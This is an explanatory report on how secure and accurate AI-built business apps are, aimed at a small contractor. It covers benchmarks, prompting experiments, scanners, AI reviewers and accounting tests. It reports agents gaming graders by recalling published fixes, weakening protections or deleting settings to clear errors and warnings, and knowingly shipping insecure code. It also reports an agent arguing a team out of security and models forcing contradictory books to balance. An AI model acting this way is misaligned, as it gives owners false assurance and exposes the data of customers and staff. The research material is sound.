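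The 11.8% score shows that agents often repeat mistakes that skilled people make, in places where mistakes are easy. The test can't show that agents write less secure code than people, because it includes only tasks that a human programmer first got wrong, which makes the human score on the first attempt zero. The projects in the test average 236,000 lines, many times the size of anything the contractor would build.

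Endor Labs, which sells a security product for coding agents, has rerun the tasks on newer models. The table combines its public ranking as of June 2026, the *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, with the September results from *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026).

| Agent and model | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|
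| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.3% | 7.8% | 14% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Claude Code, Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

Agents have become better at writing secure code, and overall scores of around 10% are out of date. But the latest gains are smaller than they look. Haynes says the share of working code that is secure rose from roughly 30% to roughly 42% with Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Opus 5 had already reached 44%, so Fable 5.1 overtook its overall score by producing working code more often.

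Fable 5.1 still left the vulnerability in 89 of its 156 working solutions, or 57%. Haynes points out that nobody can tell the 67 secure ones from the rest without reading them all. The contractor has nobody to do that. Haynes estimates that the reading would cost about $7,800, assuming an engineer at $100 an hour spends half an hour on each solution, while running the agent cost $672.

The exact scores may be unreliable because SusVibes draws on public repairs, which models may have seen in training. Compagna (2026), also writing for Endor Labs, found that some agents had recalled the published repair and that others had benefited from loopholes in the grading. The company first reported 22.9% for Claude Opus 4.7 in Cursor, but the June ranking gives the same combination 18.4%. Endor Labs now excludes some compromised tasks from the score and uses them to detect agents that are reciting an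 answer. It estimates that results are uncertain by at least two to three percentage points, so the order of the top three models means little.

### Programmers' everyday sessions

The best source for a direct comparison with human code is *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of almost 18,000 real coding sessions from programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. The logs record which lines the agent wrote and which the human wrote. The researchers ran Semgrep, a widely used security scanner, on each project before and after every saved change and counted the new findings.

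Changes written almost entirely by an agent introduced 0.47 new findings per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 for changes written by the human alone and 0.15 for changes the two wrote together. The agent's changes also fixed more old findings than the human's did, 0.08 per 1,000 lines against 0.04, but not nearly enough to close the gap.

The ratio of almost four to one should be treated with some caution. One rule produced a third of the findings. It flags build scripts that refer to someone else's code by a label, because that person could later move the label to different code. That risk is real, but it is unrelated to whether a stranger can open the firm's customer list, and an app built in a browser with Lovable may have no such script. Another 13% came from a rule about how JavaScript programs put together file names. A finding from either rule is a reason to look at the code. Unlike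 Deng and colleagues, Baumann and colleagues did not try to exploit what the scanner found.

The human code may also have looked safer than it was. The rate across all changes was 0.13, barely above the human rate, so vibe-coded lines can have made up only a few percent of the total. But 41% of the sessions were vibe coding, so the changes attributed to humans must have been much larger on average. Very large changes often include copied or machine-generated files that set off few warnings, and if these did, the human rate was misleadingly low. Programmers also choose when to vibe code, and may do so more often on new projects, where there is more to get wrong.

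Other features of the data make vibe coding look better than it would be at the contractor. Baumann and colleagues classify a session by how many of the lines the agent wrote, so someone may still have read the code in a vibe-coding session. The users were programmers, and they objected to or corrected the agent's work after nearly half of their prompts, both in vibe-coding sessions and in the others. The most common type of user was an expert who demanded precise changes. The contractor's office manager can object only to problems she can see, such as the size of a button, so she would miss a missing check on the server.

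It is probably a coincidence that the scanner's figure of 0.47 is close to the 0.41 confirmed flaws per 1,000 lines that Deng and colleagues found across their 200 apps. The two methods probably found mostly different flaws. A scanner works largely by recognising dangerous patterns, and the most common flaw in the audit was a missing access check, which leaves little pattern to recognise.

### Veracode's repeated tests of models

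Researchers have tested models on short, risky tasks since 2021, when Pearce and colleagues found vulnerabilities in about 40% of the code GitHub Copilot suggested for such tasks. Back then, Copilot completed a programmer's code a little at a time, so the figure is now only of historical interest.

Veracode, a company that sells scanners and other security tools, has run the same kind of test on more than 100 models. Its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes 80 tasks, spread evenly over four programming languages and four types of vulnerability. In each task, the model completes a short piece of code from a comment that describes what the code should do but gives no hint about security. The model can do this securely or insecurely, and Veracode's own scanner checks whether the result contains the vulnerability.

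Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (July 2026) put the average pass rate at 56%, almost the same as the year before. GPT-5.5 led the 11 new models with 68%, followed by GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.8 with 62%, according to eSecurity Planet's *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security*. Six of the 11 scored between 50% and 53%. An average over so many models would move slowly even if the newest were much better, but none of the new models matched the 72% that Veracode recorded for GPT-5 Mini in October 2025.

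The average hides very large differences between types of flaw, which Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) sets out:

- Models passed 87% of the tasks on encryption, where they had to avoid outdated methods.
- They passed 83% of those on SQL injection, in which text typed by a visitor changes a command to the database.
- They passed only 15% on cross-site scripting, in which text typed by one person runs as code in another person's browser.
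- They passed 12% on log injection, in which an attacker plants false entries in the program's record of events.

Cross-site scripting could easily affect the invoice app. If the app displays a fitter's notes without cleaning them up, someone who gets hold of a fitter's login could enter code that runs when the office manager opens the job. False log entries would matter less, because nobody at the contractor reads the logs. Veracode suggests that models do well when the danger is visible in a single line and badly when they must trace text through several parts of a program.

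Veracode's test leaves out broken access control, the most common flaw in the 200 live apps. It also tests models on their own, whereas a coding agent can look through the whole project, run the program and revise its work. That difference may partly explain why Veracode's scores stayed flat while agents improved on SusVibes. Veracode also doesn't tell its models to follow good security practice, whereas Endor Labs tells its agents to do so. Neither company is neutral, since high failure rates help sell their products, but both publish enough of their method for readers to see what the figures cover.

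### Published vulnerabilities traced to AI tools

Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* starts from published vulnerabilities, unlike tests and audits, which look for flaws that may never have been reported. A vulnerability reported in software that other people use often receives an entry in a public list under a CVE (common vulnerabilities and exposures) number. The project finds the fix, traces the code's history back to the change that introduced the flaw, and checks that change for an AI tool's signature. Between 1 May 2025 and 24 March 2026, it linked 78 CVE entries to AI tools and rated 43 of them critical or high.

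The number of cases per month rose quickly. Georgia Tech's April 2026 article on the project, *Bad Vibes*, counts about 18 cases in the last seven months of its 2025 data and 56 in the first three months of 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* lists six of the 2026 cases in January, 15 in February and 35 in March. The rise doesn't prove that AI-written code became less secure, because people were also producing far more of it.

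The radar undercounts because it can't recognise AI-written code once someone has removed the signature. Hanqing Zhao, a researcher on the project, said in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* that the true number was probably five to ten times higher. His example was OpenClaw, an AI agent program that seems to be largely vibe-coded. It has more than 300 security advisories, but the team could confidently link only about 20 to AI. Claude Code and GitHub Copilot top the radar's list partly because they leave the clearest signatures.

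The 78 cases can't be turned into a vulnerability rate, because the radar doesn't measure how much AI-written code exists. The contractor's invoice app would never appear in it, because CVE entries generally cover software that many people install. If a stranger found a security hole in an app used by seven fitters, there would be no public entry and perhaps no report to the owner.

### Does AI-written code cause one breach in five?

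None of the research on vulnerability rates establishes the popular claim that AI-written code is behind one in five data breaches. To establish it, an investigator would have to take a set of breaches, find the flaw that let the attacker in each time, and work out who or what wrote the faulty code. Deng and colleagues confirmed that outsiders could exploit the flaws in 182 live apps, but they did not measure how many attackers had done so.

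The available figures make the claim look doubtful. Verizon's 2026 study of data breaches, which Veracode quotes in its 2026 report, found that attackers got in through a software vulnerability in 31% of cases. If vulnerabilities in AI-written code caused 20% of all breaches, they would account for about two thirds of the breaches that began with a vulnerability. AI-written code could also have caused some breaches in other ways, for instance by leaking a password, but such cases would have to be very common to bring the total to 20%.

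Georgia Tech's count supports the same conclusion. By March 2026, the radar had scanned 46,831 security advisories, about 11,200 of which came with a repair. Of those, 78 (0.7%) were linked to AI. Even if the true number were ten times as high, the share would be about 7%. Advisories are an imperfect stand-in for breaches, since attackers use a few vulnerabilities heavily and ignore most. The share linked to AI has probably grown since March, but it would have had to grow a great deal to change the conclusion.

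A claim that AI-written code causes one in five breaches could easily come from a survey in which 20% of companies reported a security incident that they blamed on AI-written code. That figure is a share of companies, not of breaches, and it depends on the companies having guessed the cause correctly. An owner who hears the claim in a sales pitch can ask how many breaches it covers and who traced them to AI-written code.

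## Getting safer code when nobody can read it

More than half of the flaws Deng and colleagues found in live apps were missing protections that nobody had asked for, so the cheapest step for the contractor's office manager is to ask the agent for them. Once the agent has built the app, she can run automated checks, have a second AI look for flaws and, for some jobs, pay a person to do the same.

### What to put in the request

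Deng and colleagues tested whether the wording of a request affects whether an agent repeats a known flaw. They picked 70 flaws from their audit, restored each project to its state just before the flaw appeared, and asked an agent for the same feature again. The baseline set-up gave a mid-range model, GPT-5.6 Terra, a short request like one a non-expert would type. Seven other set-ups each changed one thing, and none of the requests mentioned the flaw. The researchers ran every set-up three times on every task, for a total of 1,680 runs, and checked by hand whether the same or a similar flaw had come back.

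| Set-up | Runs with the flaw, out of 210 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 54 | 25.7% |
| Request says the code must be ready for production | 23 | 11.0% |
| Agent has a security add-on | 25 | 11.9% |
| Request asks for well-structured code | 48 | 22.9% |
| Request asks the agent to review its changes | 50 | 23.8% |
| Stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol | 55 | 26.2% |
| Weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna | 83 | 39.5% |
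| Request gives detailed technical instructions | 96 | 45.7% |

Telling the agent that the code must be ready for production more than halved the flaws and costs nothing. The security add-on, a ready-made set of instructions that the agent loads, reduced them by about as much. Paying for the strongest model made no difference, although the weakest model was clearly worse.

The self-check barely helped, although "now check your work" is what most people would think of typing. A more specific question may work better. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026), 64% of the code was secure when the model criticised its own work in specific terms, compared with 56% when the criticism was general. The office manager could ask, "Can one fitter open another fitter's timesheet?"

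Detailed technical instructions nearly doubled the number of flaws. Deng and colleagues think the agent followed them so literally that it used less of its own judgement about security. Someone without technical training could easily cause the same problem by copying an impressive specification from a forum. *How to mitigate vibe-coding risks*, a guide for small teams from the security company Kaspersky, also recommends detailed prompts, but its prompts list protections, such as scrambled passwords and a limit on login attempts, whereas the ones in the replay described how to build the feature. Like Kaspersky, Deng and colleagues recommend asking for security explicitly. They also recommend leaving out technical details that the user doesn't understand.

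The benefit of the production-ready request depended on the kind of mistake. With it, flaws caused by hidden security rules returned in 6.1% of runs instead of 24.2%. Flaws that arose when an agent cleared an error by weakening a protection returned in 25.9% of runs instead of 48.1%, though these figures come from only nine tasks. The office manager should therefore be most careful when she asks an agent to repair something that has stopped working. She could add "without weakening any security check" to her request, although nobody seems to have tested that phrase.

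Agents also knowingly shipped insecure code in 90 of the 434 runs where the flaw returned (20.7%), often with a warning or comment instead of a fix. The office manager can't read the code, but she can read the agent's closing message to the end, copy out every warning, and tell the agent to fix each one before she publishes. *SecureVibe* (2026), a study of how to train more secure agents, also suggests that noticing a problem isn't enough. For GPT-5.6 Sol's working code, passing the security tests correlated more strongly with having written the relevant protection (0.47) than with having planned for the risk (0.29).

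### What a better request does for a whole app

Even the best rate in the replay leaves a lot of risk, because an app consists of many tasks. Suppose that building the invoice app involves ten tasks like those in the replay, and that the outcomes are independent. If each task has a 25.7% chance of producing the flaw, the chance of at least one flaw in the app is 1 − 0.743^10, or about 95%. At 11.0% per task, it is about 69%. The lower rate is still worth having, because it reduces the expected number of flaws from 2.6 to 1.1.

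These figures are too high for ordinary work, because the researchers chose tasks that had already gone wrong once. A request for bigger buttons carries much less risk. The outcomes are also probably not independent, since an agent that forgets a check on one page may well forget it on the next, which would concentrate the flaws in fewer apps. However, the researchers counted only the flaw they were looking for in the replay, so a run without it could have contained others.

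Luck also plays a large part. In 22% of the combinations of task and set-up, three identical runs did not all give the same result. So the office manager can't conclude that her wording works just because a friend used it without trouble.

### Why SusVibes found little benefit

Zhao and colleagues tested prompting on SusVibes, their set of 186 tasks in established programs, and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. In one experiment, SWE-agent, running on Claude 4 Sonnet, first chose the likely weaknesses from a list and then wrote the code with those in mind. In the other, the researchers told it which type of weakness the task was prone to.

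When the agent chose for itself which type of weakness to guard against, the share of solutions that both worked and were secure rose from 11.8% to 14.5%, but the share that worked at all fell from 57.0% to 50.0%. When the researchers told it the right type, those shares were 15.1% and 55.4%. Even then, nearly three quarters of the working solutions were insecure.

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. Zhao and colleagues' agents already had a general reminder to consider security, so that experiment measured the effect of adding further hints, whereas Deng and colleagues added a sentence to a request that had no security reminder. Deng and colleagues' replay recorded only whether the flaw returned, so it can't show whether the safer code still worked. Claude 4 Sonnet is a 2025 model, so newer agents may make better use of a hint.

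Existing code may matter too. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) reports that agents tend to match the security of the code they add to, even when nobody tells them to follow it. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 100% of the security tests when the surrounding code was secure and 68.0% when it was insecure. The contractor has an advantage because the invoice app starts from nothing. If the office manager asks for security in her first request, later additions have better examples to copy.

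### A longer list of security requirements

Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, tested this kind of first request. He wrote descriptions of 100 web apps and had Claude Code and Codex each build every app twice, once from the description alone and once with an added paragraph of security requirements. He ran the same scanners on all 400 apps. For both agents, the added paragraph cut the findings from about 20 per app to between 13 and 14. Serious findings in the apps' own code fell from 103 to 54.

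Most of the improvement was in routine settings, such as the instructions an app gives to a visitor's browser. Andročec did not check whether an attacker could exploit any of the findings. His paragraph included the requirement that matters most for the invoice app: "Enforce proper access control so users can act only on their own resources." But scanners are very poor at finding flaws in access control, so the experiment can't show whether that sentence worked. The result can also depend on the scanner. In *LLM-CSEC* (2025), a prompt telling the model to act as a secure assistant reduced the types of weakness found by CodeQL from 37 to 29, but increased those found by Snyk Code from 10 to 12.

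But the longer paragraph also doubled the number of packages the apps relied on, and serious warnings about packages rose from 198 to 344. Some of the packages were unnecessary. Andročec compared 38 pairs of apps whose descriptions involved no users or logins. With the security paragraph, 36 of the 38 apps included a package for logins or sessions, compared with 17 without it. The office manager should therefore ask only for protections that suit the job. Her stock dashboard, which runs on one office computer, doesn't need a password system.

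For the invoice app, she might write: "Real staff will use this, so it must be ready for production. Each fitter may see and change only their own entries, and the server must check this every time. Keep all passwords and keys out of the code." No study has tested these exact words, but they combine the request that did best in the replay with the rules an agent is most likely to leave out.

An agent may not follow a request for secure code. In *The VibeSec Reckoning*, Koul, Moss and colleagues (2026) describe how their team at the software consultancy Thoughtworks took over a marketing colleague's vibe-coded prototype. The AI recommended making a file store public and, when the team objected, replied that every company does so. It offered a secure alternative only after they firmly refused. The team concluded that rules in a prompt must be backed by automated checks that block unsafe code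 whatever the agent does.

### Code scanners

Code scanners do poorly on AI-written code, although they are cheap, often free, and an agent can install and run one in minutes. The table combines results from three papers. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, people checked the scanners' verdicts. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) ran scanners on working programs from three collections of programming tasks. *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) ran them on 25 real applications with 30 known access control flaws.

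| Code tested | Scanner | Insecure programs or flaws caught | Flagged programs that were insecure | All programs that were insecure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written samples | CodeQL | 34% | 67% | 39% |
| AI-written samples | Semgrep | 54% | 52% | 39% |
| Tasks with few recognisable patterns | Semgrep, Bandit | 4% to 6% | 75% to 83% | 62% to 87% |
| Web app servers, one model | Semgrep, Bandit | 32% | 39% | 41% |
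| Tasks chosen because scanners react to them | Semgrep, Bandit | 80% to 94% | 48% to 61% | 46% to 58% |
| Known access control flaws | CodeQL, Semgrep | 0 of 30 | n/a | n/a |

A scanner's warning is informative only if flagged programs are insecure more often than programs in general. CodeQL's warnings meet this condition in the first row, but not for the web app servers, which are closer to what the contractor would build. Of the flagged web apps, 39% were exploitable, compared with 41% of all the working ones.

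Duarte and colleagues use an invoice program to explain the zero in the last row. One of its pages shows an invoice to anybody who is logged in. The code checks for a login, which a scanner can detect, but it doesn't check that the invoice belongs to the person asking. A scanner can't flag that omission from a general rule, because another firm might let everyone see every invoice.

Scanner output is also hard to use. In *Vibe Coding in Practice*, Waseem, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) ran one scanner on seven small vibe-coded apps and got 970 issues, or about 139 per app, with 801 rated high severity. Deng and colleagues confirmed a median of six flaws per vulnerable app. The two studies used different methods, but an office manager who received 139 warnings couldn't tell which ones to worry about.

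She would probably paste the whole list into the agent and ask it to fix everything. Lunghi and colleagues show how this can go wrong. In their tests, each web app had to accept connections from outside its container, but a scanner warned against the setting that allowed this. The models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, although the prompt told them to put the task first. The warnings disappeared, largely because the apps no longer worked, and with the strongest model the share of working apps fell from 65.9% to 48.0%.

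The same method helped that model when the warnings suited the task. On one collection, the share of programs that were both working and secure rose from 52.5% to 64.4%. But the model reached 63.5% without a scanner when asked to criticise and revise its own code. If the office manager does pass on scanner warnings, she should save a copy of the app first, have the agent deal with one warning at a time, and try the app again after each repair.

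### Checks with results a non-engineer can use

A secret scanner looks for secrets that an agent has left in the program's files. Kaspersky recommends one called TruffleHog but gives no detection rate, and there seem to be no recent measurements of how well secret scanners work on vibe-coded apps. Their warnings are still unusually easy to act on. If the scanner reports a key to the firm's email service, the office manager can log in, cancel the key and create a new one. If the warning was false, she loses a few minutes. She should cancel the key even if the agent has already deleted it from the code, because older copies of the project may still contain it.

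App builders such as Lovable and Replit offer their own security scans, which have access to the builder's database and hosting settings, where much of the danger lies. Deng and colleagues cite a 2025 public vulnerability record about Lovable sites whose databases had inadequate rules on who could read which rows, so visitors could obtain other people's data without logging in. A built-in scan can detect that such a rule is missing, but like CodeQL and Semgrep, it can't determine whether an existing rule is the right one, because that depends on the business. There seem to be no independent figures for how many flaws the built-in scans catch. The office manager should run the scan and not publish while it shows a serious warning, but a clean result is only weak evidence that fitters can't see each other's entries.

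She can test that herself with two accounts, without reading any code. She logs in as one fitter, opens a timesheet and copies its web address. Then she logs in as another fitter, in a different browser, and pastes the address. If the first fitter's timesheet appears, the app has broken access control. She should repeat this for every kind of page, and again without logging in. Professional testers do this more thoroughly and also send requests straight to the server, including requests to change or delete records, which an office manager can't easily do from the screen. An app that passes her test may therefore still be unsafe.

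### A second AI as reviewer

An AI reviewer can work out from the code who should have access to what, which a scanner can't, and it does this much better when given a procedure. When Duarte and colleagues told an agent only to look for access control flaws in their 25 applications, it found 3 of the 30 flaws. The same model found 19 when they had it list every address at which an application accepts requests, work out what rule should apply to each, and try to construct a request that would break that rule. A second AI confirmed about half of its reports.

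The applications in that test had a median of 220 such addresses, so an undirected agent easily missed most of them. The invoice app might have 20, which an agent could cover more easily. The office manager can still use the method by asking for a table of every page and action in the app, who is allowed to use each one, and what enforces that. She can't verify what enforces the rules, but she knows better than a programmer whether a fitter should be able to see customers' phone numbers.

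In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how well current models review code changes. They gave eight models the same 265 changes, each of which had introduced a real vulnerability into software such as Firefox, without saying what was wrong. The best model, Grok 4.6, correctly explained 78.1% of the flaws, and the worst, MiniMax M3, 32.5%. Claude Opus 5.5 found 74.0%, at an estimated $0.44 per change and in under 90 seconds.

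These are good results for less than the price of a cup of coffee. But the models were tested on systems code written by experts, and many of the flaws were memory-handling mistakes that web apps rarely have. The models found nearly three quarters of the memory flaws but only about half of the logic errors, which are more like the problems the invoice app probably has. The study also didn't measure false alarms.

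Special security tools don't always work better than a plain request. OpenAI's Codex Security found 8.3 percentage points fewer flaws than the same model did without it, while Anthropic's Defending Code found 7.7 points more at about ten times the cost. Ready-made security instructions for reviewers can also be weak. *How Effectively Do Security Skills Guide Coding Agents in Vulnerability Detection* (2026) tested such add-ons on the Linux kernel, an exceptionally difficult program. Five of the best produced a fully correct diagnosis in only 6.05% of runs on new flaws, and 11.20% after the researchers improved them.

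Koul and colleagues recommend asking the AI to play an attacker and try to break into what it has just built. They write that this reliably turns up flaws, but give no figures. *Discovery or Memorization?* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a harder version of the task, using running copies of real applications with 132 flaws in their business rules, such as one that let a user create an access token in an administrator's name. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, succeeded in 23.11% of its attempts, each limited to 20 minutes and $5. All six agents did better when they could also read the source code, with the average success rate rising from 11.1% to 18.1%, so it makes sense for an app's owner, who can supply the code, to do so.

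Some of the newest models may refuse to help. In a follow-up with larger budgets, the researchers recorded all 20 attempts by GPT-6 Astra as blocked, presumably by safeguards against hacking. If an office manager gets a refusal or an empty report, that doesn't mean the code is safe.

### Sorting the AI's reports

An AI's list of flaws is easier to read than a scanner's, but it still contains false alarms. In Deng and colleagues' audit, one agent did most of the sorting of real flaws from false alarms by trying to build a harmless attack for each reported flaw. Two people then checked the flaws it had kept and rejected only about 8%.

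The office manager can ask for the same thing in plain terms: "For each problem, show me on the test copy how someone would do it." If the agent logs in as one fitter and opens another's timesheet in front of her, she can see that the problem is real without judging the code. Problems the agent can't demonstrate may still be real, but she can have the demonstrated ones fixed first. After each repair, she asks the agent to repeat the attack and checks that it fails. She should do all this on a copy with invented customers, so that the agent can't damage real records.

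An audit as thorough as Deng and colleagues' is within reach of a small firm. Using AI to review each of the 200 apps four times took about 128 hours of computing time, or less than 40 minutes per app. But the researchers had the expertise to settle doubtful cases, and the contractor would have to pay for that expertise.

### Whether AI can replace the missing reviewer

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that AI has become good enough to take over code review entirely. An agent can read the whole program, the tests and the history at once, and it examines every change with the same attention. People who review AI-written code tend to approve it because it looks right and the tests pass, so their approval gives little assurance. They also can't keep up with the amount of code. Monperrus would have a separate agent review each change and call in a person only when the agent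 is unsure or the risk is high.

This argument is stronger for the contractor than for the software teams it addresses, because the contractor has no human reviewer to give up. Human reviewers are also less reliable than an owner might assume. When Lunghi and colleagues asked two software engineers with seven and eight years of experience to judge the same 50 programs, they agreed on only 33. One considered 30 of them secure, and the other considered 17 secure.

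Monperrus acknowledges that an AI reviewer may share the blind spots of the AI that wrote the code, and suggests using several different models. Yang, Yang and colleagues found that their three leading models together caught about nine in ten flaws, clearly more than any one alone, for under $10 per change. But all eight models they tested missed the same 23 flaws. If the models' misses were independent, we would expect almost no flaws to be missed by all eight. The contractor should use an AI reviewer from a different company than the agent that built the app, and still assume that it has missed something.

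The usual objection to optimism about AI review is that attackers have the same tools. In *Frontier AI* (2026), New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre warns about this, as the Australian agency does, and advises organisations to assume that someone will eventually get in. It also advises having experienced people filter out false alarms and guide the AI, but the contractor has no such people.

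Checking still helps, because the owner has the source code, which attackers usually lack, and he can search for flaws before the app goes online. An attacker who uses the same model will probably miss some of the same flaws. But the attacker can wait for a better model. In the test of 265 changes, GPT-6 Sol found 58 flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, and missed only four that the older model had found. A review from last year is a poor guide to what an attacker can find now, so the office manager should repeat it with a current model every few months, even if nobody has changed the app.

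AI review is therefore much better than no review, but it can't do all the reviewing the firm needs. Monperrus himself reserves human approval for high-risk changes and for regulated code where a named person must be accountable. Of the contractor's jobs, the customer portal and the supplier payments would need that approval.

### Paying a person to check

The owner can buy a code review or a security test, and he should know which one he is getting. In a code review, a programmer reads the program and can find a flaw on a page that no tester thought to try. In a security test, often called a penetration test, a specialist attacks the running app with test accounts and reports how far they got. This shows what a stranger could do, including through bad settings that aren't in the code. Neither service normally checks whether the app calculates an invoice correctly.

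The contractor's managed IT provider has never looked at any code, but it can help by setting up a test copy of the app, running a secret scanner or closing off access from outside the firm. If it offers a "security test" of the app, the owner should ask whether a person will try to open one user's records from another user's account. If the test is fully automated, he may be paying for a scanner he could run for free.

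Security firms usually quote for each job, and prices vary widely. A full test of even a small web app commonly costs several thousand dollars, because it takes a specialist several days. Having a programmer read the code can be cheaper. At perhaps 300 lines an hour, reading the invoice app's 5,000 lines would take about 17 hours. That would cost roughly $1,700 at the $100 an hour that Haynes assumed for an engineer. Reading only the parts that handle logins, permissions and secrets might take half a day and cost about $400.

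To get more for his money, the owner should supply the source code, a test copy with invented records, logins for two fitters and one manager, and the table of who may do what. He should ask for a report that a non-engineer can follow, with the steps to reproduce each flaw. He should also agree in advance on a second check after the agent has made the repairs, because the agent might remove the symptom and leave the flaw.

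A review also covers only the version the reviewer saw, and an agent can rewrite half the app the next day. The owner should either leave the reviewed parts unchanged or budget for another review whenever they change. Testing at $3,000 a year comes to $250 a month before any upkeep, and a subscription to a finished product may well cost less.

Paid review isn't worth the money for the stock dashboard and the quote calculator, because outsiders can't reach them. Even the reduced version of the invoice app is worth the half-day review once fitters use it over the internet, because an intruder could still alter their hours. If the office manager later wants to add customers' names and addresses, the owner should pay for a full security test first or drop the idea.

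## Checking that invoices, payroll and payments are right

An app with secure logins can still bill a household twice or underpay a fitter. The contractor can catch these errors more easily than security flaws, because the owner and the office manager already know what most of the results should be.

### Rounding, rates and dates

Suppose a fitter uses three parts on a job, each priced at 1.12, and the tax is 20%. The tax on one part is 0.224. If the program rounds the tax on each part, it adds 0.22 three times, or 0.66, and the customer owes 4.02. If it adds up the prices first, the tax is 20% of 3.36, or 0.672, which rounds to 0.67, and the customer owes 4.03.

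An agent will pick one of these methods, probably without mentioning it, and the tax authority's rules determine whether the choice is allowed. In the UK, *Rounding on invoices and rounding at retailers*, part of the internal manual of the tax authority, HMRC, lets a business that issues VAT invoices round the total tax down to a whole penny. A business that calculates tax line by line can round each line to the nearest penny, but not down. So a British contractor could defend either 0.66 or 0.67. HMRC generally doesn't let shops round down, because their customers would pay the same price and HMRC would receive less tax. HMRC also accepts other methods if the result is fair and reasonable.

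Other countries have their own rules. The office manager can look up her tax authority's guidance on rounding or ask the accountant who closes the year. Then she should type the three lines into QuickBooks and check that the app gives the same answer. If it doesn't, customers' payments will keep differing from their invoices by a penny.

Using the wrong tax rate costs a firm more than an error of a penny, and agents may use outdated rates because they learned from old text. In its *Developer keynote*, the payments company Stripe reports that agents consistently recommend a needlessly complex way of taking payments, although Stripe now offers more modern ones. *TaxCalcBench* (2025) gave models all the information they needed for 51 American tax returns, but the models consistently used the wrong tax tables and misjudged eligibility. Those models are now old, but newer ones may also use outdated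 rates, because tax rates change after a model's training ends.

A wrong date can make a calculation wrong even when the rates are right. A program may read 03/04 as 4 March when it means 3 April, or apply a new rate based on the invoice date when the law uses the date of the work. The office manager should have the agent keep every rate and its start date in a list that the accountant can check once a year without opening the code.

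### How a retry pays a supplier twice

The contractor has decided to buy its supplier payments program, but the owner still needs to know about repeated payments in order to question the vendor. A double payment can happen like this:

1. The program sends a payment service a request to pay a pump supplier $480.
2. The service pays the supplier and sends back a confirmation.
3. The connection drops before the confirmation arrives.
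4. The program assumes that the payment failed and sends the request again, so the service pays another $480.

A missing reply doesn't show whether the payment failed or only the confirmation got lost. The usual solution is a unique reference for each payment, which programmers call an idempotency key. The program creates the reference once, saves it with the bill, and sends it with the first request and every retry. The payment service stores the result of the first request under that reference. If a retry arrives with the same reference, the service returns the stored result without paying again. Stripe's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency* describes the same method for making sure that a customer's card is charged only once.

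The protection fails if the program creates a new reference for each attempt. It can also expire. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the company may delete references once they are 24 hours old, and it then treats a retry as a new request. If a payment goes out on Friday but its confirmation is lost, a retry on Monday could therefore send it again. To prevent this, the program should keep its own record of each attempt and check what happened to the old payment before it tries again.

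A reference protects against paying twice only if the payment service checks it, so one that just appears on the bank statement gives no protection. A reference also doesn't help when a supplier sends the same bill twice under different numbers, or when the bank's website freezes and the owner enters the payment again.

Payment services usually offer a test mode that uses no real money. The owner can ask the vendor, or the office manager can ask her agent, to simulate a lost confirmation in test mode and retry the payment. The service's own list of payments should then contain only one.

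### Missing data and invented figures

If a fitter forgets to enter Tuesday's hours, the payroll program should stop and report the gap. A faulty program might instead treat the blank as zero and pay him for four days, or fill in the usual eight hours, and the payslip would look normal in both cases. An agent can easily introduce this fault while fixing a crash, because the quickest way to stop a program from crashing on a blank is to put a number there.

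If the ledger shows $312.40 more than the bank, an agent told to make them agree can add an "adjustment" of $312.40. The totals then match, but no one has found out why they differed.

*FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence of how the pressure to balance affects AI models. It tested six models on preparing accounting entries and a balance sheet from bundles of invoices, bank statements and contracts for invented businesses. The best model got 46% of the balance sheets exactly right. In about a third of the bundles, the documents contradicted each other, and the right answer was to report the contradiction instead of producing a balance sheet.

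The researchers then had an ordinary ledger program add up the models' entries and show the models where their balance sheets differed from the totals. This raised the share of correct balance sheets by 30 to 33 percentage points in the three models they tested. But Claude Haiku 4.5 identified contradictions 52 points less often, and Qwen 3 17 points less often. Gemini 3 Flash did so 13 points less often, a drop that could be due to chance. The feedback seems to have led the weaker models to try to reconcile documents that could not be reconciled.

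Asking an agent to "make the books balance" is therefore dangerous. It is probably safer to ask it to list everything that doesn't match and change nothing, although nobody seems to have tested this. The office manager should also require a source document for every entry and open some of those documents. Gemini 3 Flash cited the wrong documents for 52% of the entries where it got the account and amount right.

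### How well AI keeps the books

Penrose, a team of AI researchers in New York, built AccountingBench in 2025 from a year of a real software company's records. Models closed the company's books each month, and Penrose compared their balances with a certified accountant's. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won't replace you (yet)* (2025), the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of the accountant's after the first month. Later, they differed by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. The models sometimes recorded transactions before understanding them and then had trouble correcting the mistakes, which compounded.

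Today's models are much stronger but still unreliable at this work. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 month-end tasks in ten invented companies. Claude Fable 5 did best, meeting 56.4% of the grading criteria. No model completed more than 2.6% of the tasks perfectly in all eight attempts.

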